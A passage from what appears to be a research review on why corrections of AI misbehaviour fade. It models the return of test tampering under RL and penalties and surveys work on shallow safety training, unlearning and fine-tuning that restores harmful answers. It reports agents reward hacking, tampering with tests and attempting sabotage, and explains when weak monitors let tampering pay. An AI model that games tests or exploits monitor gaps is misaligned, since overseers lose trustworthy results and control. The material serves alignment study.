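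Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, trace the delay to the bad actions. Once the middle action dominates, the occasional bad action pulls the average reward below 0.9, so the middle action still looks better than average. Because the agent chooses it so often, training reinforces it strongly. Their alternative method multiplies each action's advantage by its surprisal, a measure of how unlikely the action was, and uses the result to shrink the updates from rare, bad actions. With this method, the agent escapes much faster from the slow starting point in the three-action example.

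Better algorithms of this kind could shorten how long a correction lasts, but they would not speed up the rare behavior's return in the two-option model, where the dominant action is already the worst one and there is no third action to help keep it dominant.

### Why the agent has to sample the behavior

The equations above describe average updates, but an agent learns from particular outputs. If p is 0.0001 and the agent writes 8,000 outputs, the chance that at least one contains tampering is:

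$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{8000} \approx 55\%$$

The agent has a 45% chance of never tampering in those outputs, and reward can't directly reinforce a behavior that the agent never samples. In GRPO, 8,000 outputs make 1,000 groups of eight. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that group.

A behavior with a probability of exactly zero would never come back through reward alone. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reaches this conclusion for GRPO. In Mroueh's experiment, GRPO training on grade-school math raised a small model's average success rate on test questions from 21% to 37.5%, but among the questions tracked individually, those that started with a success rate of zero barely improved. Mroueh estimated each rate from 50 samples, so some questions measured at zero may have had a small chance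 of success.

Language models don't normally give any output a probability of exactly zero, so making a behavior rare in a corrected agent usually only delays it. If each output has a 0.0001 probability of tampering, the first case takes 10,000 outputs on average to appear. A run of a million outputs would contain about 100 cases even if the probability never rose.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a more general version of this limit. If a model's outputs for a prompt all earn nearly the same reward, the average update from that prompt is close to zero, even if a much higher reward is possible. They note that this can happen when finetuning is meant to reverse an existing behavior. They found a considerable number of such prompts in three of the seven text-generation datasets in a standard benchmark, and reinforcement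 learning did little to improve the rewards on them.

Using Adam, an optimizer that automatically rescales updates, didn't stop prompts with varied rewards from dominating the combined update, because Adam rescales that update only after the prompts have been combined. GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt separately, which helps when a prompt's group of responses contains at least one success but not when it contains none.

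SFT on transcripts of tampering gets around this barrier because it raises the probability of tampering whether or not the agent would have sampled it. If every training example in the two-option model showed tampering, z would rise at the rate h(1 − p), and p would reach one half after a time of about 5.6/h from p = 0.01, or 10.2/h from p = 0.0001. A small amount of SFT can be enough for later reinforcement learning to make progress. On some of their datasets, Razin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning after SFT on 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward it achieved after SFT on all of them. They wanted to teach useful behavior, but the mechanism would also work for a few tampering transcripts in a corrected agent's training data. Experiments are needed to determine how well rarity protects a language model that trains only on its own outputs.

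### What a reference model can hold back

With a KL penalty of weight β and a reference model that tampers with probability q, training in the two-option model maximizes:

$$pD - \beta\left[p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the policy at which the reward and the penalty balance:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\,e^{D/\beta}$$

The odds of tampering are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(D/β). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the general form for any number of outputs and describes it as the unique optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. A correction lowers the prior odds of tampering, but enough reward can outweigh any nonzero prior.

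Because the multiplier is exponential, the result changes abruptly with β. Suppose q is 0.0001 and D is 1. With β = 0.2, the odds of tampering grow by a factor of about 148, and its final probability is about 1.5%. With β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000, and the final probability is about 69%. Tampering becomes the more likely option when β falls below D/ln((1 − q)/q), which is about 0.109 here.

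Deeper suppression helps in this setting. With β = 0.2, tampering can reach 60% if the reference model tampers 1% of the time, but only 1.5% if it tampers 0.01% of the time. The choice of reference model matters just as much. Lambert notes that it is usually the instruction-tuned model but can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. If the developers use a copy from before the correction that tampered 30% of the time, tampering can reach 98% under the same penalty.

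These figures assume the standard objective, and GRPO behaves differently. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation but leaves the penalty as it is. When one behavior dominates, the standard deviation is small, so the penalty counts for less relative to reward. The form of penalty in GRPO also has a different effect from the one in the standard objective. For two answers and very large groups, they show that the better-rewarded answer settles at a probability of at least:

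$$\frac{1}{1+\beta^2}$$

This minimum holds however rare the answer was in the reference model, as long as its probability wasn't zero. With β = 0.2, the minimum is about 96%, compared with 1.5% under the standard objective. With groups of two, the minimum is 80%. Vojnovic and Yun cite 0.04 as the default weight in a widely used training library, which gives a minimum of 99.8% for large groups. In this model, a penalty of that size would do almost nothing to stop tampering from eventually taking over. The formula describes where training settles but doesn't show how long that takes, so the sampling barrier could still delay the behavior's return for a long time.

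Some developers set β to zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the objective then leaves out the original model, which makes catastrophic forgetting possible. Other developers keep the penalty but update the reference model during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains that in long runs the penalty can eventually dominate the objective and progressively shrink the agent's updates. The team therefore periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the agent, which let the agent keep improving.

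Resetting the reference model also lets reward increase a rare behavior further. With β = 0.2, tampering first climbs from 0.01% to 1.5%. If the developers don't notice and make this agent the new reference model, the odds of tampering can grow by another factor of 148, which brings it to 69%, the same as training once with β = 0.1. A second reset would take it to 99.7%. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the general rule that, if every earlier round has converged, the optimum in round i is the same as with the original reference model and a penalty of β/i. In its experiments, however, resets worked better than lowering β on that schedule, probably because each reset keeps the agent close to outputs that the reward model scores accurately. Developers therefore have good reason to use resets, but they should measure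 suppressed behaviors before each one.

An entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied, acts like a reference model that gives every option equal probability. Mei, Xiao and colleagues show that such a bonus speeds up learning but shifts the optimum. In the two-option model with a bonus of weight τ, the odds of tampering settle at exp(D/τ), where D is the reward for tampering minus the reward for honesty. If a correction makes D equal to −1 and τ is 0.2, the probability of tampering can't fall below about 0.7%, however long the correction lasts. If later tasks neither reward nor punish tampering, the bonus alone would push that probability back toward 50%. A real language model spreads its probability over far more outputs, so the pull toward any one of them would be much weaker.

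### How large a penalty has to be

Developers can also penalize tampering. If a monitor catches it with probability d and each catch subtracts a penalty c from the reward, tampering earns D − dc more than honesty on average. The penalty alone deters tampering only if dc exceeds D. If D = 1 and the monitor catches one case in five, c has to exceed 5. If the monitor's success rate later falls to one in ten, a penalty of 6 is no longer enough, and tampering earns 0.4 more than honesty on average.

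Tampering can earn less than honesty on average even when one method of tampering earns more. Suppose the agent knows two ways to tamper and uses them equally often. The monitor catches the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, and the penalty is 5. On average, tampering earns 1.5 less than honesty, but the second method earns 0.5 more, so training can eliminate the first method and then reinforce the second. The developers need dc to exceed D for every method the agent might sample, not just on average.

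A penalty below break-even can still reduce tampering when it is combined with a reference model, because D − dc replaces D in the formula for the odds. With q = 0.0001, β = 0.1 and D = 1, tampering ends at 69% without a penalty. An average penalty of dc = 0.5 reduces that to 1.5%, even though tampering still gets more reward than honesty.

Rad and colleagues find a similar break-even point for graders that sometimes make mistakes. They subtract the share of bad answers a grader accepts from the share of good answers it accepts. If the difference is positive, GRPO drives bad answers toward zero, and if it is negative, bad answers take over. The size of the difference affects only the speed, and a difference of 0.5 requires roughly twice as many steps as a perfect grader. They tested this by adding errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python. As predicted,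 its accuracy improved when the difference was positive and declined when it was negative. They also note that the grader's error rates can change as the agent changes, so a difference that starts positive may turn negative.

The relevant comparison for tampering is with honest attempts at the same task. Tampering may succeed less often overall because agents resort to it on harder tasks, where honest attempts would do even worse.

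### What the model leaves out

The two-option model describes a single prompt, but a measured tampering rate is an average over many. An overall rate of 0.01% could mean that the agent tampers 0.01% of the time on every task, or 1% of the time on one task in a hundred. In the second case, plain policy gradient needs about 108 units of time to bring tampering to one half on those tasks, compared with 10,017 in the first case. If the agent then generalizes from those tasks to others, the overall rate could rise much sooner than we would expect from the average.

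The model also leaves out drift from other training, such as that in the Pong experiment, because its parameter changes only through tampering and honesty on this one task. Such drift could raise a behavior's probability past the sampling barrier before the agent had ever sampled it, and reward could then reinforce it. Drift could equally lower the probability.

Mathematical guarantees are weaker when situations share parameters. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves that policy gradient still finds the best action when actions share features, provided the features meet certain conditions. Mei and Osband give an exact counterexample in which their own method converges to a poor policy because two situations need conflicting changes to the same parameters. Their method still recovered from bad starting points faster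 than ordinary policy gradient in an image-recognition experiment with a neural network.

D is unlikely to stay constant either. If tampering always passes and honest attempts pass with probability s, D is 1 − s. As the agent gets better at honest coding, s rises and the pressure to tamper falls. If the developers then move to harder tasks, s drops and the pressure rises again. Low reward for honest attempts also preceded the rebound in Wu and Tang's models.

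*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) gives evidence that rewarded behavior does not always spread. Zhang trained three small models on 250 Python tasks for 400 steps, using GRPO with groups of eight and no reference model. The tasks had only about three tests each, so some wrong programs passed every time the models wrote them. The share of these programs stayed flat in two models and fell in the third. An audit of all 2,821 cases from the first model confirmed that about 48% were wrong, and the rest included cases where the stricter tests were at fault.

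One likely reason is that a wrong program that passes earns more reward than a program that fails, but the same reward as a correct one, so D between the wrong program and the correct one is zero. The errors also varied. All 55 wrong programs in the largest category were different, so reinforcing one may have done little to make the others more likely. Tampering differs in both respects, because it can pass where honest attempts fail and the same trick can work on many tasks. Zhang's models were also making ordinary mistakes that nobody had trained them to avoid, and 400 steps may be too few for a slow increase to become visible.

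## Is the suppressed behavior still stored in the network?

The two-option model reduces an agent to a single number, the log-odds of tampering, which a correction lowers and reward can raise again. A real network also has internal structure that this number doesn't describe. When a corrected agent rarely tampers, the correction may have removed the structure that produced the tampering, or it may have left that structure intact but inactive. A residual representation is internal structure that supports a behavior and remains after the behavior stops appearing.

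Researchers often find that corrections leave such structure behind, and they call these corrections shallow. Some shallow corrections change only the start of an answer, some change how the network uses its existing parts but not the parts themselves, and others work only in situations that resemble the training data. A correction can be shallow in one of these ways and thorough in another.

### How an answer begins

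A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chooses each one in light of those before it. The probability of an answer is therefore a product. If h₁ is the first token of a harmful answer h to a request x, and h₍>1₎ is the rest, then:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

A correction can make a harmful answer rare by reducing only the chance that the model starts it. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer half the time and finishes 90% of those it starts, so it gives the full answer 45% of the time. If a correction cuts the chance of starting to 0.1%, the full answer becomes 500 times rarer, but the model still finishes 90% of the harmful answers it starts.

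Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that ordinary safety training mainly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of its answer to a harmful request. They studied Llama-2 and Gemma, open models from Meta and Google with about 7 billion parameters each, and compared the safety-trained version of each with its base version, which had learned to predict text but had no safety training. They paired each of 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer and used KL divergence to measure how much the two versions' predictions differed at each token of the answer. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than over the later ones.

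Safety training can get most of its effect by teaching a model to begin its answers with a few words of refusal. The base version of Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Forcing its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the rate to 2.1% without any safety training, and the same opening lowered Gemma's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. People who write "I cannot" seldom go on to comply, so a base model has already learned from ordinary text how to finish a refusal. The safety-trained Llama-2 began 96.1% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

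The opposite test shows that safety training had little effect further into the answer. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama-2 produced harmful text 42.1% of the time, and given 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time.

Qi and colleagues trace this to gaps in the training data. People who write example answers don't start complying and then refuse halfway, so the supervised fine-tuning data contains no such cases. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it almost never receives a penalty there. The Pong agent stopped receiving penalties for much the same reason.

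Later training also does the most damage at the opening of an answer. Six updates on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens. To check whether those early changes were responsible, the researchers repeated the training with a penalty for departing from the safety-trained model, strong over the first five tokens and weak after that. The rate ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

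The penalty also helped when the training data was harmless. Training Llama-2 to summarize conversations raised its rate of harmful answers to 23.4%, but only to 3.2% with the penalty, and the summaries were nearly as good. Ordinary training on the same data raised Gemma's rate only from 1.8% to 2.0%, although its safety training was also concentrated in the first few tokens, so a shallow correction can survive some kinds of further training.

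Corrections don't have to be shallow in this sense. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that divides the training into stages, and measures how strongly each suppresses unsafe answers, token by token. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average suppression across three models was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. Qi and colleagues also deepened the effect by training Llama-2 to recover from answers that had begun badly.

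The model may also have learned more than its output shows. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examines hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes as it processes each token. The researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn at various points in an answer. The hidden states at those tokens separated harmful answers from harmless ones, more clearly the further the answer had gone. The signal was much weaker at the answer's ordinary tokens. The network can thus contain the information that an answer is harmful while the model continues writing it. In that case, the network lacks a link from that information to a refusal late in the answer.

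### Inside the network

A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer adds something to a running hidden state x. Part of every layer is a block of neurons whose combined output is:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each neuron i has weights k, which determine which hidden states x activate it, and weights v, which it adds to the state when active, making some words more likely and others less likely. The function σ keeps the neuron's activation near zero unless x matches k. A correction could change v, or it could leave both sets of weights unchanged and alter x so that the neuron no longer activates.

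Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found the second pattern when they used DPO to stop GPT-2 medium, a small early model, from producing toxic language. They located neurons whose output pushed the model toward insults and obscenities. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic language, DPO lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. It barely changed the weights: every component, including the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means that the weights point in the same direction. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted x away from the states that activate the toxic neurons.

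This suggested an easy way to undo the correction. The researchers multiplied the k weights of seven toxic neurons by ten so that they would activate more readily. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, close to its original value, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

That experiment shows that the neurons can still produce toxic language, but not that quieting them made the corrected model less toxic. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tests this by setting the activations of toxic neurons in several uncorrected models to the levels they have after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. Most of the correction therefore lies in other parts of the network, and the seven-neuron experiment may have overpowered the correction instead of reversing it.

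According to Lee and colleagues, an earlier study by Jain and colleagues (2023) found instead that a language model fine-tuned on synthetic tasks learned "wrappers" in its late layers, which adapted the output to each task. Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference, though they did not test this. DPO's penalty discourages large departures from the original model, which would favor small changes everywhere, while ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty and permits large changes in one place.

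More recent evidence comes from unlearning, a type of correction meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, whom a model can't have read about elsewhere. The researchers taught the facts to two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters, and then used DPO to make the models say they didn't know the answers for two of the authors. When both the teaching and the unlearning were in English, the smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, had its score for correct answers about those two fall from 93 to 3 out of 100.

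The team then compared the model's hidden states for the same questions before and after unlearning. The states stayed similar through the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the later ones, where the model turns its internal state into words. This would make sense if the model still retrieved the facts and unlearning only stopped it from stating them.

To test that possibility, Xiang and colleagues had a separate copy of the model unlearn other authors and recorded how its hidden states changed. They subtracted this change from the first unlearned model's hidden states while it answered questions about the two forgotten authors. Qwen regained about half of the lost knowledge, and the larger Gemma2-9B regained about 90%. Because the model received no further training and the subtracted change came from questions about different people, the facts could only have come from the model's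 own weights. This makes the result better evidence of storage than fast relearning is.

The percentages are best cases, since the researchers tuned the strength of the intervention on the forgotten questions themselves. Random changes of the same size also recovered a little. The early layers had also changed somewhat. In a second analysis, the hidden states for Chinese questions had clearly separated from their positions before unlearning by layer 10. They had not returned to where they were before the model learned the facts, so unlearning seems to have moved them somewhere new. The models had learned these facts in a short round of fine-tuning, and Xiang and colleagues caution that knowledge from the original training may respond differently.

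### Beyond the situations in the training data

A correction that affects much more than the start of an answer can still fail in a different kind of task. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) studied models that had learned to cheat in coding environments from Anthropic's training runs. The models also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious people and attempting sabotage. After RLHF safety training with ordinary chat prompts, they behaved well in tests that resembled chats but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools.

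A developer who tested this model only with chat questions would have concluded that the correction had worked. If customers later used it mainly as an agent, the measured rate of misbehavior would rise even though no weight had changed. Lu and colleagues' coding agent has the same problem, since it stopped cheating on repaired tasks but kept cheating on unrepaired ones. In such cases the behavior never stopped in the second setting, so it can reappear without any further training. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that more varied safety training was effective, which suggests that the narrow range of prompts largely caused the problem.

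Testing across languages is a cleaner way to measure how far a correction spreads, because the same fact can be stated in each language. Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen the invented facts in one language, had it unlearn the facts about the two authors in the same language or another, and then asked about those authors in the language used for the original teaching.

| Facts learned and tested in | Score before unlearning | After unlearning in that language | After unlearning in English | After unlearning in German | After unlearning in Chinese |
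|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 3 | 76 | 86 |
| German | 90 | 4 | 49 | 4 | 87 |
| Turkish | 99 | 4 | 44 | 70 | 82 |

Unlearning in Chinese left nearly all the English and German knowledge in place. Unlearning in English had a much wider effect, removing more than half of what a model taught in Turkish could say in Turkish. Before unlearning, that model had scored only 11 when asked in English, so the correction worked through a language in which it could barely answer. Xiang and colleagues propose that questions in different languages lead to a shared internal representation, which the model can't always express in every language. A correction can reach well beyond its training data, but how far is hard to predict.

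### Relearning from harmless data

If a correction leaves knowledge in place, later training might accidentally lead the model to use it again. Researchers call this benign relearning when the new data contain none of the forgotten content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hu and colleagues made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel and then trained it on general descriptions of the characters. The model reproduced the passage afterwards, even though the descriptions didn't include it.

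Yoon and colleagues found that sharing a topic with the forgotten material gives new text much less advantage in restoring it than a later set of tests by Hu's group had suggested. In those tests, training data closer to the forgotten topic brought back more of it, but the datasets differed in size, so some models received more updates than others. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of updates and recorded the highest recovery during training, most of the advantage disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless filler text in imitation Latin restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter did.

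Yoon and colleagues suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more. They took a version of Llama-2 that had learned the TOFU facts and made it unlearn ten of the invented authors. The test questions all asked for an author's full name in nearly the same words, usually identifying the author by place and date of birth. The researchers then trained copies of the model, each on one of two harmless datasets. One contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as their genres and awards. The other asked for the full names of different authors.

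To confirm that the second dataset was closer in form, the researchers counted the smallest number of single-character edits, d, that would turn one text into another:

$$\text{similarity}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

Here |s| is the length of a text, so identical texts score 1. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the questions about different authors and 0.23 for those about the same authors. The table shows how often the model then gave a forgotten author's full name.

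| Steps of further training | Same authors, other questions | Different authors, same question |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

With only ten forgotten authors, each name changes the score by about ten percentage points, so the small decline after step 23 means little. The gap between the columns is much too large to dismiss for that reason. The gap is more surprising because the questions about the same authors contained their names, and sometimes their birthplaces, but still restored nothing. The same pattern appeared with all three unlearning methods the researchers tried.

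Their explanation resembles the findings about refusals. Nearly all the answers to the test questions begin with a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. Unlearning made the stock phrase much less likely but had less effect on the name itself. When the researchers supplied the phrase, the unlearned model completed it with the correct name about 90% of the time. Training on the names of different authors makes the phrase likely again, and the model then completes it with the names it had unlearned.

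A further experiment by Yoon and colleagues supports this account. They reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning, so that the method could no longer succeed by targeting one fixed pattern. Supplying the stock phrase then produced the right name 30% of the time after 25 steps of unlearning and never at the later checkpoints. After 50 steps, training on the names of different authors no longer brought anything back. How much of a behavior remains after correction can therefore depend on the variety of the examples as well as on the method.

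How much of the behavior returns also depends on the method used to suppress it. Some copies of the model were trained to refuse or to answer "I don't know", which is how most safety training works. They stopped giving the names sooner than copies trained with unlearning methods designed to lower the probability of the original answers. But the copies trained to refuse or say "I don't know" also regained nearly all the names within a few steps of further training, while the others regained fewer.

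These experiments use short facts in rigid sentences, where form is easy to separate from topic. Yoon and colleagues got a similar result with real knowledge about Harry Potter. Trivia questions about other fictional worlds restored the model's answers, while passages about Harry Potter had little effect, even though they answered five of the ten test questions at least in part. None of these studies trained an agent, but for a corrected coding agent, the equivalent of sentence form might be a familiar sequence of actions, such as opening a file, changing one value and running the tests again. Harmless tasks with that sequence could then be riskier than tasks that merely involve tests.

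### Comparison with a model that never learned it

Fast recovery doesn't prove that the network still stored what it recovered. A model that has forgotten a fact may be able to work it out from related facts, and further training may make that easier. As with savings, the test needs a control that never learned the material, in this case a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten data.

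Yoon and colleagues included such a control. The retrained model never produced any of the ten names on either dataset during the further training, so the names recovered in their main experiment must have come from something that unlearning had left behind. The Harry Potter test has no such control, because it would require retraining Llama-2 without any text about the books. Some of the recovery there could be the model relearning how to answer trivia questions.

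Invented names are an unusually easy case, since nothing else in the data hints at them. Real facts often imply one another. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, studied this problem in knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts in the form of two things and the relation between them, such as Paris, capital of, France. A simple model of a graph represents every thing and every relation as a list of numbers and scores a fact by the distance:

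$$d = \lVert h + r - t \rVert_1$$

Here h stands for Paris, r for the relation and t for France. A small distance means the model treats the fact as true. Companies use such models for search and recommendations and keep training them as new facts arrive.

The researchers used several unlearning methods to delete 10% of the facts in a standard graph, then continued training on true facts that did not include the deleted ones. To measure how much the model still knew, they hid one end of each deleted fact, had the model rank the possible answers, and averaged 1 divided by the correct answer's rank. A score of 1 means the model always ranked the correct answer first. The original model scored 0.273 on the deleted facts. A model retrained without them scored 0.221, slightly above its score of 0.214 on ordinary test facts. Most of the original model's apparent knowledge of the deleted facts was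 therefore inference, which no unlearning method should be expected to remove.

The retrained model also improved during the further training, so Fazel and colleagues counted only the difference as failed forgetting:

$$\text{excess} = (M^{u}_{\text{after}} - M^{u}_{\text{before}}) - (M^{r}_{\text{after}} - M^{r}_{\text{before}})$$

M is the score on the deleted facts, and u and r mark the unlearned and retrained models. When GraphDPO, an existing method, was used for the unlearning, the unlearned model's score rose by 0.079 during further training. The retrained model's score rose by 0.035 under the same training, so about 44% of the apparent return would have happened without any old memory. The remaining 0.044 is still about three quarters of the gap that had separated the original model from the retrained one.

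The control also changes how the methods compare. Fazel and colleagues designed an unlearning method that predicts how later training will move the model and allows for this when deleting a fact. Its score on the deleted facts rose by 0.063, only 20% less than GraphDPO's, but its excess over the retrained model was about half as large. These excesses are approximate because the retrained model's own rise varied between 0.034 and 0.042 across random seeds, which put GraphDPO's excess anywhere from 0.037 to 0.045.

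The excess in the graph seems to come from numbers that different facts share, not from a hidden copy of each fact. To make the model forget that Paris is the capital of France, an unlearning method changes the numbers for Paris and France. This also disturbs other facts about them, such as which river runs through Paris. Further training on those facts repairs them by moving the numbers back, which also restores the deleted fact. Fazel and colleagues found that the return depended on the numbers for the things in the graph, which deleted and new facts share, and hardly at all on the numbers for the relations. In such a model, a residual representation can be just neighboring knowledge that the deletion slightly disturbed.

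Test tampering is probably more like these connected facts than like invented names. An agent that has never tampered already knows how to edit files and what a test checks, so it might learn to tamper quickly under the same reward. Suppose a corrected agent returns to tampering after 200 steps. If a matched agent with no history of tampering needs 2,000 steps, most of the speed comes from something the correction left behind. If the matched agent needs only 250, a perfect correction would have delayed the return by only about 50 more steps.

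## Why can training on unrelated data undo a correction?

A small amount of training on ordinary questions and helpful answers can bring a suppressed behavior back. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters until neither gave a harmful answer on a standard set of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of harmless instructions and answers. After about 25 updates, the models gave harmful answers to between 60% and 86% of the requests. Other skills declined much less. When the researchers first trained the same two models on science questions instead, fine-tuning on the same 100 examples lowered their accuracy by 13.5 and 4.7 percentage points.

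Unrelated data doesn't always do this much damage. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on conversation summaries weakened Llama-2's safety training but barely affected Gemma's. Two theories try to explain why corrections can be so easy to disturb. One, elasticity, is that the model learned from an enormous amount of text before the correction. The other, alignment dynamics, is that SFT makes the model's current answers less likely.

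### A small correction after a large pretraining set

Language models first learn to predict a huge body of general text, a stage called pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that the size of this body of text makes later corrections fragile. Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A program can use the model's predictions to store a text in fewer bits, and the number of bits is:

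$$L(x) = -\sum_k \log_2 \pi(x_k \mid x_{<k})$$

A token takes one bit to encode if the model gave it a 50% probability, and about ten bits if the model gave it a probability of 1 in 1,000. Training a model to predict its data is therefore the same as training it to compress that data.

When one model compresses several datasets together, its best probabilities are averages of each dataset's probabilities, weighted by size, so the largest dataset dominates. Ji and colleagues consider a pretraining set, a much smaller correction set, and a later fine-tuning set that is smaller still. Their theorem describes how the model's fit to the first two changes as the fine-tuning set grows. The fit to the correction set changes faster, by a factor on the order of the ratio of the pretraining set's size to the correction set's. If the pretraining set is 100,000 times larger, the fit to the correction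 set changes roughly 100,000 times as fast, up to a constant.

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the softer spring further. Dataset size |D| plays the role of stiffness, and the change in KL divergence between the model and each dataset plays the role of stretching:

$$|D_{\text{pretraining}}|\,\Delta \text{KL}_{\text{pretraining}} \;\approx\; |D_{\text{correction}}|\,\Delta \text{KL}_{\text{correction}}$$

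Ji and colleagues call this property elasticity and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behavior when developers try to correct it. Rebound is a corrected model's tendency to return toward its pretrained behavior under further training, and to return faster the more heavily it was corrected.

The theorem rests on the strong assumptions that every token is a 0 or a 1 and that the model learns the tree of possible answers perfectly down to a depth that increases with model size. It also relies on the assumption that answer probabilities follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution in every dataset. Ji and colleagues regard this last assumption as the main limitation of their theory.

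A bigger gap may be that the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together. Developers usually fine-tune on the new data alone, so the training no longer includes pretraining text that could weaken the correction. The direction of the change is also unclear. The paper measures compression as a constant minus the code length, so a higher value should mean shorter codes, but Ji and colleagues interpret a rise as worse compression. The case for elasticity therefore depends mostly on experiments.

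### Do heavily corrected models revert faster?

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues divided a supervised fine-tuning dataset into three equal parts and saved a copy of the model after training on each part. Each copy then answered new prompts, and the researchers trained the copies on one another's answers. In all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse. For Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters on Alpaca, the loss was 0.159 when the second copy trained on the first copy's answers and 0.202 when the first trained on the second's.

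Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Training loss also depends on how predictable the target text is, so going backward may look easier partly because the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers.

To test for rebound, the researchers trained Llama-2 and a small Gemma model on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of negative reviews or unsafe answers. The models given the most examples in the first stage began the second with the best scores, but their scores fell fastest and ended up below the others'. The decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to the models being close to their pretrained behavior. In the film-review task, they saw similar patterns when they reversed the order of the two stages and when they used DPO for the second stage.

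Larger Qwen models declined faster at first than smaller ones. TinyLlama, a small open model, also declined faster at first when it had been pretrained on more text. The TinyLlama result is the closest to a direct test of the theory, because the amount of pretraining changed while the model's size and design stayed the same.

However, the second stage of these rebound experiments used data that directly contradicted the first. Guo and colleagues used harmless data, and their results don't suggest that heavier correction makes a model more fragile. They corrected some copies of each model with 256 examples and others with about 10,000. After correction, none of the copies gave harmful answers. They then trained each copy on 100 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly, another general instruction set.

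| Model and later training data | Harmful answers after a correction with 256 examples | Harmful answers after a correction with 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, Alpaca | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1, Dolly | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 79.6% | 67.8% |

The heavier correction did better in all four cases, although 60% is still a poor result. With two training methods that limit disruption to the model, the heavier correction did worse on Qwen, producing 2.5% harmful answers against 0.1% with one method and 24.5% against 18.7% with the other. These models had also already been safety-trained by their developers, unlike the pretrained models in Ji and colleagues' experiments. Heavily corrected models may therefore revert faster when trained on opposing data but not when trained on unrelated data.

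### How SFT weakens a model's current answers

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) starts from the training updates instead of the amount of data. It defines an alignment score S as the probability that a model's answer to a randomly chosen prompt is aligned, meaning that it meets some standard, such as being safe. It then calculates how one SFT update changes S.

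In the simplest version, the model answers a single prompt with a single output. It gives each output a numerical score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. SFT raises an output's score in proportion to how often it appears in the training data, and lowers it in proportion to how often the model already gives it. The identity-kernel assumption is that changing one output's score leaves the other scores alone. With a learning rate η, a small update then changes S by:

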